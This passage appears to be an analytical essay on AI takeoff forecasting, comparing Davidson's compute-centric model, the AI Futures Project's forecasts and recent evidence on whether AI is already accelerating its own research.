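In 2023, when forecasters had much less data on AI doing research, Open Philanthropy published a compute-centric model by Tom Davidson. It estimates the time between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of compute with algorithm quality. With investment growing and AI speeding up research, the median simulation took three years, which means effective compute grew more than 20-fold a year.

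Those three years aren't comparable with Gan's 18 months because Davidson's starting point comes well before the Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model put artificial general intelligence in 2040 under its original settings, but compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project now relies on trends in AI performance instead of using comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI needs.

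Another older debate was about whether progress would jump. In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) mapped the arguments for and against such a discontinuity, which could happen if, for instance, a new insight suddenly let developers make much better use of the chips they already had. It treated this separately from whether AI would then speed up its own development. Gan's path has strong feedback of that kind but no jumps. A jump would make a lead measured in months even less informative, because a single discovery could let a follower catch up.

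The current forecasts are shorter but still very uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's takeoff forecasts, as of October 2026, have medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster. Gan's 18-month case matches the longest median, and the 36-month case is well within the range the forecasters consider possible. For a forecaster with a median of nine months, the takeoff is more likely than not to be too short for Gan's fitted race.

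In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30 percent chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years. His model's figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The AI Futures Project's later update assigns a lower probability to very fast takeoffs because it simulates the training runs needed to use better algorithms. Other changes raise that probability. Lifland increased his estimate of how quickly research taste improves after seeing early results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which suggest that Anthropic's Opus 5 matches human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

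Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, adjusts both ends of the range. He gives a takeoff a one-in-four chance of taking at least six months regardless of the model's output, in case research has bottlenecks that aren't in the model. He also caps the length at two, five or ten years in most simulations, because AI could help produce more chips. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't include any slowdown a government might impose.

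### Has the feedback already started?

In November 2026, OpenAI published new evidence about the speed of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which tracks pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before developers train it to reason or act as an assistant. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse 13 of OpenAI's models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would need more than three and a half years to repeat the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, compared with about six months at the new rate.

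That is strong evidence of faster pretraining progress at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of feedback. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of research and unused compute at once. Such a catch-up would fade once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

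The measure also has limits. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

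Loss also doesn't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at that loss. Abilities can therefore appear abruptly even when loss falls steadily, which makes the old question about discontinuities relevant again.

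More direct evidence of feedback comes from Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* disagrees, because OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents could not yet have helped much. Anthropic's later speedup might be the same one-off gain, arriving a year late.

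Even if METR is right about the cause, forecasters can't determine *b* from a single doubling. They would need to see how long the next doubling takes, and whether it comes from AI's own research or from more chips. If *b* is well below 1, they would have little time to act on the answer.
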